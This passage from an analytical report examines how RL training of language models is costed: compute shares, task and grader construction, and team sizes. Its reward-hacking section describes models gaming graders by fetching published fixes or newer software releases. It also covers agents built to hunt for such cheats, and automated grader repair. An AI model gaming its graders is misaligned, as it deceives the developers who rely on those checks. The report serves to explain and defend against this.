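The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' own filings, but the OpenAI total and all three percentages are outside estimates. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them. Z.ai's filing covers only compute that it bought from other companies. If it also did research on its own machines, final runs made up an even smaller share.

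The percentages are shares of spending, and final runs could account for a higher share of FLOPs. Chips sit idle during experiments when jobs fail or researchers stop to find a bug, whereas developers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. This seems unlikely to overturn the main finding that most R&D compute goes to something other than final runs.

This limits what anyone can learn from the earlier table. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on R&D compute, including $90 million on final pretraining runs and $10 million on final RL runs. RL then makes up 10% of spending on final runs, but its share of the whole budget could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other $900 million went to RL, to 91%, if all of it did.

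RL may well need more experiments than pretraining for each dollar of final training, because its methods are newer and short tests can be misleading. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used only about a quarter of the chip-hours they spent developing and testing their RL recipe. But pretraining needs experiments too, and one failed attempt at a very large model can cost more than many small RL tests. None of the three companies has published a breakdown of its experiments by training stage.

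The OpenAI percentage is also dated because it covers 2024, when RL was a small part of the final runs. A company that now runs RL for months on a finished base model might spend a larger share of its budget on final runs, or it might need even more trial runs to find out which tasks and settings work.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has released more about its compute than most large developers, though not the split between pretraining and RL. Epoch AI, using figures reported by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for developing models and $2.7 billion for running them. The company's October 2026 IPO filing showed that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Less than a third of this went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Anthropic's compute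 spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that total spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published a snapshot of how it uses this compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It chose the measure partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In the week covered, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the R&D work that AI itself carried out, safety's share was about 12%.

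Anthropic considers these percentages conservative because it left out the compute for its safety classifiers and work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentages don't measure overall effort.

The split between safety and other research doesn't show how much went to RL, because safety projects and projects to improve the model's programming can both use it. A single week would also be a poor guide to the balance between the stages. Large pretraining runs take months, so a week in the middle of one could look very different from a week after it ended.

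On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year on less than 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier, and had trained some on much less. In McCandlish's view, outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and much of the recent progress came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also confirmed that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

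This sets an upper limit on RL compute for most of these models but doesn't show RL's share of the total. A model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOPs would fit the statement whether RL used 5% or 60% of them. Because the statement covers only "most" of the models, any exceptions could include the largest ones.

On H800 chips, a final run at the limit of 10^26 FLOPs would cost the $160 million to $370 million calculated above, or only 2–4% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. If the whole run were RL at 5% utilisation, it would cost about $1.1 billion, or 13%. These figures are rough because Anthropic uses other chips and negotiates its own prices. They fit the finding that final runs take a minority of R&D spending, although Anthropic released several models in 2026 and some may have used more compute.

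### Guesses about particular Claude models

Anthropic didn't say which models used fewer than 10^26 FLOPs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about the compute behind frontier models, guessed that they include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models used more, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs to pretrain. After the announcement he changed several assumptions at once:

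| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Pretraining FLOPs by the standard formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov chose his new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, and a smaller model with more RL would fit it equally well. Subtracting the revised figure from 10^26 therefore does not show that RL took at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOPs.

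The number format also affects a run's cost. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ by a factor of two in chip-hours. Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement doesn't specify the format.

The statement can't be assumed to apply to other companies either. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledges he can't see their training data. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the size of any one model's RL run can't be worked out from a company-wide total.

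### Shared base models, teachers and generated data

SemiAnalysis estimates that, for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, 55% of compute goes to post-training and RL and 7% to pretraining. Anthropic's filing, which shows that most of its compute went to R&D, is equally compatible with this split and the opposite one. Evaluators with inside access can't settle the matter in public either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

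Even with complete accounts, we would have to choose what to count, because developers often build several models on one base. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. This suggests that most of the improvement came after pretraining. But Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so we can't use the losses to tell how much RL each model received.

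Reusing a base model can make RL's share of spending look smaller than it is. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining, then trains three models separately from that base, with $5 million, $20 million and $80 million of RL. If each model's total includes the full cost of the base, RL makes up 5%, 17% and 44% of the three totals, less than half each time. But the developer paid for the base only once, so it spent $105 million on RL and $100 million on pretraining. Denain and Wu avoid this problem by counting a shared base only once when a company releases both the base and a later version.

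Developers can also train a model on text that another model has written, which is a form of distillation. Say a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion:

teacher's writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOPs

student's training: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs

Generating the training text takes more than three times as many FLOPs as training the student on it. It takes about 27 times as much chip time at the utilisation rates assumed earlier, 5% for generation and 40% for training. A developer could count the compute used for generation as part of the student's training, as a separate research cost or as inference. Epoch AI also asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher.

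Distillation can also make it harder to separate spending on RL from spending on pretraining. If a new model's pretraining text includes solutions from a teacher model trained with RL, the new model benefits from RL compute that is counted only for the teacher. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly on the output of the larger Mythos 5. If so, a total for Opus 4.8 that left out Mythos 5 would understate the compute behind its abilities.

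The teacher model may belong to another company. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's own models. The compute that produced Claude's answers would be part of Anthropic's cost of serving customers, while MiniMax would count only the compute it used to train on them.

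## The cost of making tasks and graders

Compute is only part of what RL costs, because developers also have to build or buy the tasks and graders.

### Why existing text isn't enough

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that people would need tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI only had to collect the text, because people had already written it for other reasons.

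RL can reuse some of this material, such as competition problems with published answers. But a web page about a software bug rarely includes a working copy of the faulty program and a test of whether a repair works. SemiAnalysis points out that developers therefore have to build most tasks from scratch.

By the count of Barnett and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take one person about six years at five minutes each. They then assume that the amount of human work in the tasks has to grow in proportion to compute. For an RL run as large as a frontier pretraining run, that gives

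6 years × (6 × 10^26 FLOPs ÷ 6 × 10^23 FLOPs) = 6,000 years

They consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude, similar to the total effort behind the video game GTA V. This figure is very rough, partly because it starts from the early estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOPs for R1, which is probably far too high. With a lower starting figure, developers would need even more tasks, but with more rollouts per task, they would need fewer.

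### One coding task from start to finish

Barnett and colleagues suggest having models rebuild existing software, since the original program shows what a correct version should do. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that trains the MiMo models, has automated a version of this. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents turn source code into coding tasks.

For example, a program might combine all the spreadsheets in a folder and have an option to skip hidden files. An agent reads the code, picks this option as the task and deletes the code that implements it, keeping the original as a reference solution. It then writes instructions that name the option and describe what the program should do, but not how.

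An agent packages the program in a container, a self-contained bundle of software that runs the same way on any server, so thousands of rollouts can start from identical copies. The agent also removes anything that would reveal the deleted code, such as compiled versions and old tests.

To write the hidden tests, an agent runs the original program on folders with and without hidden files and records the results. A review then removes any requirement that isn't in the instructions. For example, if the instructions require an error message but don't specify its wording, the test has to accept any wording. The model can't see the tests while it works, because the system adds them only for grading.

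The system runs the tests six times, each in a fresh container. The tests must fail in both runs on the incomplete program and pass in all four runs on the original. This exposes tests that pass by accident or give different results from one run to the next.

The tests may still reject correct solutions that differ from the original. A coding agent therefore attempts the task four times, and another agent compares its judgement of each attempt with the test result. The tests are too weak if a wrong solution passes and too strict if a correct one fails. A separate agent tries to cheat by searching the container for leftover copies of the solution. Ye and colleagues discard tasks with confirmed defects at this stage, though other developers repair such tasks.

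Finally, a strong model makes several attempts, and the task is kept only if some succeed and some fail. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers. They heard similar requirements, with several interviewees wanting a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

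A task also becomes less useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A task at that pass rate still provides 0.88 bits per rollout, so the reason is probably that harder tasks make better use of the compute. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks, whereas they can reuse the same pretraining text for successive models.

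### Reward hacking and repairs

Besides wasting a task, a flawed grader can train the model to cheat. If one rollout in a group of 16 solves the task and another exploits the grader, both get an advantage of +2.65, so the update reinforces the cheating as strongly as the real solution.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking is therefore a labour cost as well as a safety problem, because someone has to read the rollouts, find the flaw, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken anything.

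Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on its newest models, describes this work in unusual detail. Many of the coding tasks came from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects. In early experiments, the model sometimes looked up the published fix, for instance by installing a newer release of the same software and copying the relevant code.

Xiaomi restricted network access and deleted later versions from each project's history. It then ran an agent that tried to cheat in the repaired environments, and the agent found many ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process until the agent found no more. It kept auditing rollouts during training in case a more capable model discovered new ways to cheat. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts in the final run, not counting any cheating the audits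 missed.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair graders automatically during training. When a detector flags a passing solution, an AI agent proposes a change to the grader. The system accepts the change only if the instructions stay the same, the flagged solution now fails and known good solutions still pass. These conditions also protect against false alarms, because if the flagged solution is correct, a fair test can't fail it while passing other correct solutions. In tests with a small model, the method almost eliminated reward hacking. The researchers had chosen exploitable tasks and shown the model examples of cheating beforehand, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary training.

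### What developers pay, and whom

Little information about prices is public. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine others, so their figures are informed reports from inside the industry, not a survey of actual sales.

| Item | Reported price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
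| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |

The prices aren't directly comparable, because a copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks while a coding environment usually contains only one. The developer also has to pay for the tasks that use the copy.

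Specialised startups build many of these environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing have also entered the market. Their main advantage is finding experts quickly to write tasks. AI developers also have their own teams, partly to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin and partly to keep their training plans secret. Some software companies probably help build environments around their own products.

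SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 environment suppliers in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and only one to three customers. Some hire programmers overseas to copy sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies, which it can reuse for later models. Even 500 would have cost about $10 million, a small part of a large developer's spending.

SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers, perhaps to keep prices down through competition, while OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall. The market has since begun to consolidate (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). New companies are still entering it, including one that simulates whole workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

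The largest reported figure comes from The Information, which wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Whether it did so isn't public. Barber and Denain note that compute would still cost far more, since OpenAI's R&D compute is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

Other large figures cover more than environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites financial data showing that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of AI models. Mercor paid roughly $410 million of that, about two-thirds, to contractors, but many of them evaluate answers instead of building environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend $500 million a year with American data companies,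 but it gives no separate figure for environments.

### How much should a task cost?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for tasks because training on them is so expensive. They run Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, and would benefit if developers agreed. Their calculation is

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per task per run

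Developers typically use a task in several experiments and production runs, and training on it five times costs $2,400. A developer that buys a poor task for $100 saves little by comparison and may waste that compute. In August 2025, the three predicted that leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They also expected developers to shift from automatically generated tasks to ones that full-time experts spend months developing.

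Each number in the calculation is open to question. The 500,000 tokens are projected from about 100,000 in 2025, assuming that rollouts become five times as long in a year. The $15 is what xAI charged for Grok 4's output. Erdil and colleagues use it because a developer could have sold the same compute to customers, which is true only if enough customers would buy it. They attribute the 64 rollouts to DeepSeek's R1, although DeepSeek reports 16 per question for its first reasoning run.

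| Assumptions for a 500,000-token rollout | Cost per rollout | Cost per run | Cost over five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's figures | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 16 rollouts instead of 64 | $7.50 | $120 | $600 |
| 64 rollouts at the estimated cost of compute | $0.70 | $45 | $224 |
| 16 rollouts at the estimated cost of compute | $0.70 | $11 | $56 |

The lower cost per rollout comes from the hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters and chips at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out attention, which could make a rollout of this length about six times as expensive if every layer applied it to the whole text. A larger model would also cost more. Mechanize's total is therefore possible for the longest tasks, but it is a poor estimate for the average task.

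With shorter rollouts, buying tasks can cost more than training on them. The 300 million rollouts in the earlier comparison with pretraining would need about 940,000 tasks at 320 rollouts each. At $200 per task, the tasks would cost about $190 million, compared with about $12 million for the compute. A developer facing these costs would have a strong reason to generate tasks automatically or use each one many more times.

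Even if the compute estimate were right, it wouldn't determine how much to spend on the task. Suppose the value of training on a task is proportional to s^a × c^(1−a), where s is the cost of building it, c is the cost of the compute and a measures how much better construction helps. For a fixed total budget, the best division is

s ÷ c = a ÷ (1 − a)

Spending equally on the task and on compute is best if a is 0.5. If a is 0.09, the developer should spend about a tenth as much on the task as on compute. Erdil and colleagues compare cheap tasks to cheap tyres on a Ferrari, which is a good argument against setting a at zero, but they do not estimate its value.

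### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He assumed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 of them, so the compute for each task costs $10 to $1,000. He thought it could be reasonable to spend within a factor of ten of that amount on building the task's environment. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or ten million at $100.

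In the comments below the post, Greenblatt expected actual spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute. Developers can quickly buy more compute from an established industry, but they can't produce more good environments as easily. He agreed with Mechanize that some high-quality environments would justify high prices, but thought it had overstated average spending within a year by a factor of ten or more. One reason was that companies also train on many smaller tasks. Another was that customers can pay three times what the compute costs the developer.

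The prices that Barber and Denain report mostly fall between the two forecasts. But they are for tasks that developers buy, and the average would be lower if it included tasks that models generate in-house.

Anthropic's figures provide a rough check of the one-tenth ratio. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, or $17.8 billion at an annual rate. If 55% went to post-training and RL, as in the outside estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, that would be about $9.8 billion a year. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would be about a tenth of that. But the $1 billion was reported only as an amount under discussion, and the 55% may not apply to Anthropic alone.

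Greenblatt's post mainly explained why he doubted a different prediction, made by some people, that AI abilities would jump suddenly once companies replaced their crude early environments with good ones. He argued that companies had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that those improvements had already contributed to the trend. A company that puts more people on environments must also take them from other work that would have improved its models. He still expected better environments to be an important source of progress, but only at about the usual pace.

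One commenter objected that this argument is like saying a market has already priced everything in, and that it is less convincing when companies lack the people to test their ideas. Greenblatt accepted that a breakthrough could happen and that progress would speed up if companies had badly underinvested in environments, but he saw little public evidence that they had.

In 2025 he also thought that models would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves, and guessed that it might take about three more years before they could. Research groups made a lot of progress towards this for coding tasks within about a year.

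### What models now write

Automated systems were already producing coding tasks from public records of software changes. According to SemiAnalysis, SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%, because it kept only changes that came with tests and a clear description of the problem, among other requirements. Ye and colleagues' method requires only the source code, so it can make tasks from software without such records. It produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. Buying that many similar tasks at $200–2,000 each would cost between $1.1 million and $11 million, though running the agents also costs money.

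They also tested whether the checks were worth the effort. They trained the same model on different sets of tasks and measured its performance on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and on 200 of their own tasks kept out of training.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
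| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on a thousand checked tasks worked about as well as training on eight thousand unchecked ones. This supports Mechanize's view that quality matters more than quantity, although here AI agents improved the quality without months of expert labour. The unchecked set skipped cleaning, repeated test runs and filtering, so the comparison doesn't show which of these steps helped most.

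Other groups have automated different parts of the work. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes 1,648 environments in four languages, built with a system that repairs failed software installations and weak tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids packaging the software by having a model inspect each proposed change and judge whether it is correct. This saves setup costs, but it brings back a grader that only estimates correctness, which the model being trained may learn to fool.

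Automation has also spread beyond code. For office tasks, Xiaomi's agents write working imitations of business software, fill them with files and database records, and check that names, dates and totals agree. They then write tasks and scoring criteria. Programs check facts such as database values, and a model judges the more open-ended parts. Xiaomi compares repeated judgements from several models to find unclear criteria. It also creates wrong solutions that look right to see whether the grader accepts them.

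This moves some of the cost from labour to compute. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, RL for the larger model cost $2.6 million, of which grading made up 12.7%, or about $330,000. The total covers generating rollouts, grading them and updating the model, but not building the tasks.

### Shared mistakes and human work

When models write the instructions, the tests and the solution, they can make the same mistake in all three. The system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) uses one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, for every construction agent. It scores each environment by

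Q = A × C × S

where A is its validity, C is how closely the parts of the software depend on each other and S is the size of the job. Multiplying them means that a large and complex task still scores zero if it isn't valid. But if the model misreads a requirement in the same way every time, its tests and reference solution will agree with each other and both be wrong.

Coding has some protection against this, because people have already written the original software and running it shows what the output should be. No program can show what a good legal memo or business plan looks like, so developers still pay specialists to decide what counts as good work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate. At $400 an hour, $2,000 for a task covers only five hours of a lawyer's time. According to EconoTimes, Mercor reported that an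 open Qwen model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27% after training on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists.

Human checks can also miss flawed tasks. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that programmers had screened by hand, and that an audit of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%. The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower if the auditors concentrated on suspicious tasks. The article also says that Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

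Xiaomi's largely automated process still involves people. Employees contribute requests from their own programming work, and the company licenses data from outside suppliers. Researchers also gave examples from earlier experiments to the agent that searches for cheating, so that it had somewhere to start. For suppliers that rely on human experts, supervision is often the hardest part. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at an AI developer had the related problem of making sure that contractors weren't having a language model write the tasks.

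## How many people each stage needs, and why

RL adds the work of making and checking tasks. Engineers also have to keep the model, the tasks and the graders running together for weeks, which is the main reason to expect RL to need more people than pretraining.

### The jobs in each stage

A pretraining team has one objective, to lower the loss on held-out text. Some members collect, clean and mix the text, while others design the architecture, keep thousands of chips working together or test the resulting model. All of them can watch the same loss curve. Because scaling laws predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones, the team can settle many disagreements with a fairly small experiment.

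RL uses training software similar to that of pretraining but adds several systems that have to work at the same time. A fault in one of them can look like a fault in the model. For example, if the servers that run the programs the model writes are overloaded, a tenth of the correct programs might time out. The grader gives these a zero, so a true success rate of 50% appears as 45%, and the updates make the model less likely to write some correct programs. Nothing has crashed, and the lower pass rate could just as well mean that the tasks are hard.

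| Work | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Text to collect, filter and mix | Tasks to build or buy, and to replace as the model improves |
| Measure of success | One loss | Many graders, each of which can be wrong |
| Software on the AI chips | Training program | Training program, generation service, transfer of new weights |
| Other machines | Storage and text processing | Thousands of isolated computers for running the model's commands |
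| Signs of trouble | Jumps in the loss, failed chips | Also reward hacking, growing rollouts, idle chips and outdated rollouts |

The tasks also differ. The production run at Microsoft whose data Lambert reproduces included at least eight kinds of problem, including web research, web development, visual questions and competitive programming. Web-research rollouts had a median of 89 turns and needed access to web pages, while competitive-programming rollouts had one turn and needed a program to test the answer. An engineer who has built a good grader for one still has most of the work to do for the other.

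Like Microsoft, many developers now merge separate specialist models into one. Lambert traces a widely used version of this method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and names DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that followed. Merging lets a coding team and a mathematics team work on their own schedules, but someone has to combine the results without losing what each specialist learned. Lambert also thinks post-training recipes changed more in the year to November 2026 than in the previous three years, so teams have had to keep rebuilding their systems.

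RL also has less of an agreed method. Khatri and colleagues write that pretraining has settled on recipes that scale predictably, while RL remains "more art than science". They had to test seven kinds of design choice before their long runs.

However, some of these jobs would exist without RL. A company that sells access to its models already employs people to make text generation fast, and RL can use much of their software. The people who manage data centres or write evaluations often serve both stages. Counting all of them as RL staff would overstate the difference in team size.

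Pretraining is also hard to organise, even though it has a single loss. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* summarises a podcast interview with Sebastian Bourgeaud, who leads pretraining for that model at Google DeepMind. He describes the work as building a whole system, not just training a network, and says his group has a limited "budget of complexity". The group sometimes accepts slightly worse performance from a simpler version of an idea, because complicated methods make later improvements harder.

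### When two programs disagree about a probability

In RL, the generating and training programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, a fault with no real counterpart in pretraining.

The difference comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so just above 256 it can represent only every second whole number. If a chip using this format adds 1 to 256, it rounds the result back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if it adds 1 + 1 first and then 256, it gets 258.

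Chips usually keep running totals at higher precision than this, so their errors are much smaller. But a language model adds up thousands of products for each of its internal values, and the two programs add them in different orders because the generating program is built to produce one new token at a time for each of many rollouts, while the training program is built to process long texts all at once. The resulting small differences pass from layer to layer.

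The final layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, z, called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary)

Suppose the generating program computes a logit of 20.06 for a token and the training program computes 20.07. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so if both programs store their results in that format, the logits round to 20 and 20.125, and the difference grows from 0.01 to 0.125. If the generating program assigns the token a probability of 10% and the other logits agree, the training program assigns it 11.2%.

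The probability ratio that RL uses to correct for changed weights is therefore 1.12, even though the weights haven't changed. The real change in the earlier example gave a ratio of 1.2, so a rounding error can look more than half as large as a real change. The error can also push a ratio past the limit at which the training procedure caps it or discards the token.

Much smaller errors can add up over a long rollout, because the probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the logarithm of each token's ratio is off by a random amount of about 0.01, the typical error over 10,000 tokens is

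0.01 × √10,000 = 1

in the logarithm. That is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in the probability of the rollout. If the errors all leaned in the same direction, the factor would be far larger. And since each update changes the model that writes the next rollouts, a bad correction can affect the data for later updates as well.

The Chinese company MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large in the final layer, and reduced it by having both programs compute that layer with 32-bit numbers. Near 20, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about two millionths apart, so the logits in the example would stay 0.01 apart and the ratio would fall from 1.12 to about 1.01. The remaining error comes from earlier layers.

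This is the precision fix that raised Khatri and colleagues' estimated ceiling by nine points. Without it, a run could look normal but level off too early. An engineer watching the curve would have no obvious reason to suspect the number format, and might blame the tasks or the size of the model.

Short tests don't catch every problem of this kind. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to 3,500–4,000 chip-hours because some designs became unstable beyond that point.

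Rounding errors can make pretraining unstable too. But the training program calculates the loss directly from existing text, so no second program's probabilities have to match its own.

The example supports the view that RL is difficult, but is weaker evidence that RL needs many people. Finding the fault took someone who understood generation software, training software and the RL method. Once MiniMax published the fix, other groups could copy it by changing the precision of one layer.

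### Repeating a recipe and inventing one

The best-known claims about tiny teams are about repeating work that a company has already done. In a conversation about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI released in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on the model's pretraining, guessed that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the same conversation that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people.

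The small team would start with OpenAI's chips, software and data, and would already know which decisions had worked. Its size measures how many people are needed to repeat a run, and excludes everyone whose earlier work made that possible.

Bourgeaud estimated that "maybe 150-200 people" at Google DeepMind worked day to day on pretraining for a new model, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. This is an informed estimate, since he was in charge, but the source is TeamDay's summary of the interview, which misspells his name. It is also the clearest evidence that pretraining has not become a job for a handful of engineers.

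The most detailed account of post-training covers Tülu 3, an open project by the research institute Ai2. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects essay by Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, describes how the project had more than 20 authors and ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of models, most of them from its own experiments, and used between 100 and 600 chips at a time. Twenty people working full-time throughout would have put in about seven person-years.

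The essay estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach elsewhere. Its general rule is that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. The Tülu figures roughly fit this rule, since 20 authors is five to ten times the size of a team of two to four.

Lambert's early-2025 estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 was much higher, at about 200 people in post-training. Meta post-trained that model mostly on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, using a method that needs no RL loop. So although people sometimes cite the estimate as evidence about RL, it is better evidence that post-training could already occupy a large team before developers scaled up RL.

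| | Repeating a known recipe | Developing a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5–10 people (GPT-4, developer's guess) | 150–200 people (Gemini 3, developer's estimate) |
| Post-training | 2–4 engineers (Tülu 3, developer's estimate) | More than 20 authors (Tülu 3); about 200 people (Llama 3.1, outside estimate) |

In these figures, team size depends far more on whether the recipe is new than on the stage. Developing a new recipe takes between 5 and 100 times as many people as following a known one, while the largest figures for pretraining and post-training are about the same. The comparison is crude because it mixes companies, years and models of very different sizes, and because none of the post-training figures is for RL alone.

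People can reach opposite conclusions from accurate staffing figures, depending on which projects they compare. Comparing the five people needed to retrain GPT-4 with the 200 who worked on post-training Llama 3.1 suggests that post-training takes 40 times as many people as pretraining. But 200 people worked on pretraining Gemini 3, and a Tülu-style post-training project needs only four, which suggests that pretraining takes 50 times as many.

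Author lists are a poor guide to how many people each stage needs. Khatri and colleagues' paper has nine authors, and their largest RL run took 100,000 chip-hours, so a small group can run RL at a scale that only a few laboratories had reached a year earlier. But the researchers used an existing set of mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, and they combined methods that others had published. They also relied on Meta's infrastructure, and the people who maintained the chips aren't listed as authors.

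Other author lists can overstate team size instead, because they may include people who spent only a few weeks on a project. Most also don't divide contributors by stage. Job advertisements are no better, since they show where a company wants to grow, and an infrastructure engineering job may involve both pretraining and RL.

### Why the core teams stay small

Lambert's essay draws on private conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, which closely guard the structure of their training teams. One of its main conclusions is that core modelling teams remain small even as their companies grow. The essay covers research on the models themselves, and most employees of the leading companies do other work.

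One reason is that larger groups are harder to coordinate. A group of n people contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible working relationships and 200 people have 19,900. Not every pair needs to talk, but many decisions in model training interact. A new data mix may change which architecture works best, and improving a model's coding may make it worse at something else. According to Interconnects, a large organisation can do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it into a good model.

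According to the essay, a company can easily add people to the teams that acquire data or create evaluations, but scaling the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data in pretraining "seems impossible".

RL probably has more work that can be divided easily than pretraining does. Pretraining teams have only a few large runs a year, and an improvement that isn't ready in time has to wait for the next one. Post-training teams can add improvements almost continuously. A company can assign one group to spreadsheets and another to legal research, and neither has to know much about the other's graders until the results are combined. According to the essay, larger laboratories often separate their reasoning teams from the rest of post-training.

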